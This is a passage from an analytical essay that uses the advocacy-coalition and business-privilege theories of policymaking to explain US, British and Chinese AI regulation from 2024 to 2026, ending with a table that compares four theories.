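Sabatier defined an advocacy coalition as people in different positions, such as officials, researchers and lobbyists, who share "a specific belief system" and coordinate their activity over time (quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Advocacy Coalitions*). Members give up a belief about policy details fairly easily when the evidence is against it. They rarely give up their basic values or their view of what government is for, and they tend to explain away evidence that threatens either. A coalition in power therefore adjusts its policies without abandoning their core. Large changes usually need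 a shock from outside, such as a disaster, a change in public opinion, or an election that replaces the coalition.

*The dynamics of AI policymaking in the US*, by Müller-Perron and a co-author, applied this theory to the Biden years. It identified two coalitions, the "innovation regulationists", who wanted minimal regulation, and the "ethical regulationists", who wanted stricter controls. It used the contest between them to explain why the United States hesitated to pass comprehensive rules. *The Dragon’s Global AI Dream* (2025) applied the theory to China, using Chinese news reports to study how technology companies and civic groups formed coalitions.

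Two coalitions are probably too few to describe AI politics in the United States. The people who wanted strict rules included critics of biased AI such as Raji, the groups that Open Philanthropy funded, and populists such as Hawley and Bannon, who would have been appalled by much of what the others believed. OpenAI is also hard to place. It first asked for regulation and then opposed SB 1047, which looks more like a company following its interests than a member of a coalition held together by shared beliefs.

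The theory predicts that while one coalition governs, new evidence will change the details of its policy but not the core. Biden's officials became much more worried about China during 2024, yet they kept expanding model testing and kept the reporting rules, which ended when a different coalition took office in January 2025. The evidence so far fits the theory well, but almost any theory allows for new presidents to change policy.

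The evidence from 2026 is more informative because the president stayed the same. After Mythos, officials took cyberattacks more seriously but kept their general dislike of regulation. This is very close to what Sabatier would have expected, and it helps explain why officials raised their estimate of one danger without raising their estimates of the others. An official who believes that regulation does more harm than good has a reason to treat each warning as a separate problem.

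The compulsory export restrictions on Anthropic's models in June fit this explanation less well. They could be classed as national security policy, where Republicans have always accepted a strong government, but then whether a policy fits depends largely on how one labels it.

### The privileged position of business

Charles Lindblom, a Yale political scientist, thought that business could influence governments without belonging to a coalition or even asking for anything. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* summarizes the argument of Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, companies decide where to invest, whom to hire and what technology to use. These decisions affect jobs, prices and growth, which no government can ignore.

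*Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) describes Lindblom's 1982 article "The Market as Prison", which argues that a government cannot order companies to invest, so it has to give them reasons to. If it passes a reform they dislike, they invest less, and the country gets unemployment or a sluggish economy as an automatic punishment. Officials learn to expect this and drop the reform before any company threatens or lobbies them. In the decision model above, they add the expected loss of investment to C.

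Blokland illustrates this with Tesla's factory in Brandenburg, a German state of about 2.5 million people. The factory was to employ 12,000 people at first, and state ministers met Elon Musk repeatedly and worked hard to accommodate him. But Tesla planned to start production in July 2021 and still had no final building permit at the start of 2022 because of environmental tests and appeals. The privilege therefore has limits, and Farrelly likewise writes that the market represses change without completely stopping it.

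Britain is the best example in AI policy of a government that seems to have put investment first unprompted. In December 2024 Starmer told the country's main regulators not to hold back investment, and there is no sign that AI companies had asked him to. Two months later Kyle promised that safety tests would not block innovation. American policy is harder to interpret, because the companies lobbied so heavily that we can't tell what officials would have done on their own.

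Lindblom's theory implies that governments should be most lenient with AI companies when their economies depend most on AI investment. Washington did not fit this prediction in either year, because Trump revoked Biden's AI order before AI investment was adding much to American growth, and his officials began reviewing models after the economy had come to depend on that investment.

Comparing countries also gives the theory little support. According to American Action Forum's *The next phase of AI*, the United States received $159 billion of the $202 billion that investors put into AI in 2025. Investors who disliked American rules had few comparable places to go, while Britain and France had to worry about losing companies to the United States. If fear of losing investment were the main cause, Britain should have turned away from safety more sharply than the United States.

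The theory better explains the form that policy took. In the June order, officials kept the review voluntary and made it much shorter than they had first planned. Evidence from the states also gives the theory some support. Jacobson and colleagues cite research finding that economic conditions, such as unemployment and inflation, did more to explain which states adopted AI laws than whether one party controlled the state government. That suggests the economy matters, though it doesn't show that legislators were anticipating what investors wanted.

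### Where the theories disagree

Much of the time, the four theories give different names to the same events.

| Event | Multiple streams | Punctuated equilibrium | Advocacy coalitions | Privileged position of business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's election | A window opens | New people decide | A rival coalition takes power | Matters little |
| Growth becomes the main argument for AI | A new problem for an old proposal | A new description | The ruling coalition's beliefs | Officials anticipate investors |
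| Mythos | A window opens | New description, new agencies | An outside shock | A danger to other businesses |

The first three theories all give the election a central role, so the policy change that followed it doesn't help us choose between them. Jones and Baumgartner don't treat Kingdon's model as a rival to their own. They think it is most relevant while officials are considering new principles, and their own account also covers the quieter periods in between.

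Sabatier and Lindblom disagree more seriously. Lindblom's theory implies that if Harris had won, she would have come under the same pressure as Trump and would probably have given up much of Biden's safety policy as AI investment grew. Sabatier's implies that her officials would have kept its core. California is the closest thing to a test, because Democrats stayed in power there and no state had more AI investment to lose. Newsom signed binding rules in 2025, which supports Sabatier, but his earlier veto of the stricter SB 1047 suggests that Lindblom is right about how much a government will demand of AI companies.

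The theories also make different predictions about model testing after 2026. In Kingdon's theory, a proposal that is not adopted before a policy window closes has to wait for the next one. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, expected a brief window right after the November midterms and thought that public concern could fade without popular policies to attach it to. Jones and Baumgartner would put more weight on the agencies that took up the subject in 2026, because officials with a new responsibility tend to keep working on it after the public has moved on. Reddy gives another reason to expect this, since better monitoring lets governments respond faster the next time a danger appears. A month after the midterms, the White House task force and the companies were still setting deadlines for the September accord. That slightly favors Jones and Baumgartner, but it is too soon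 to tell.
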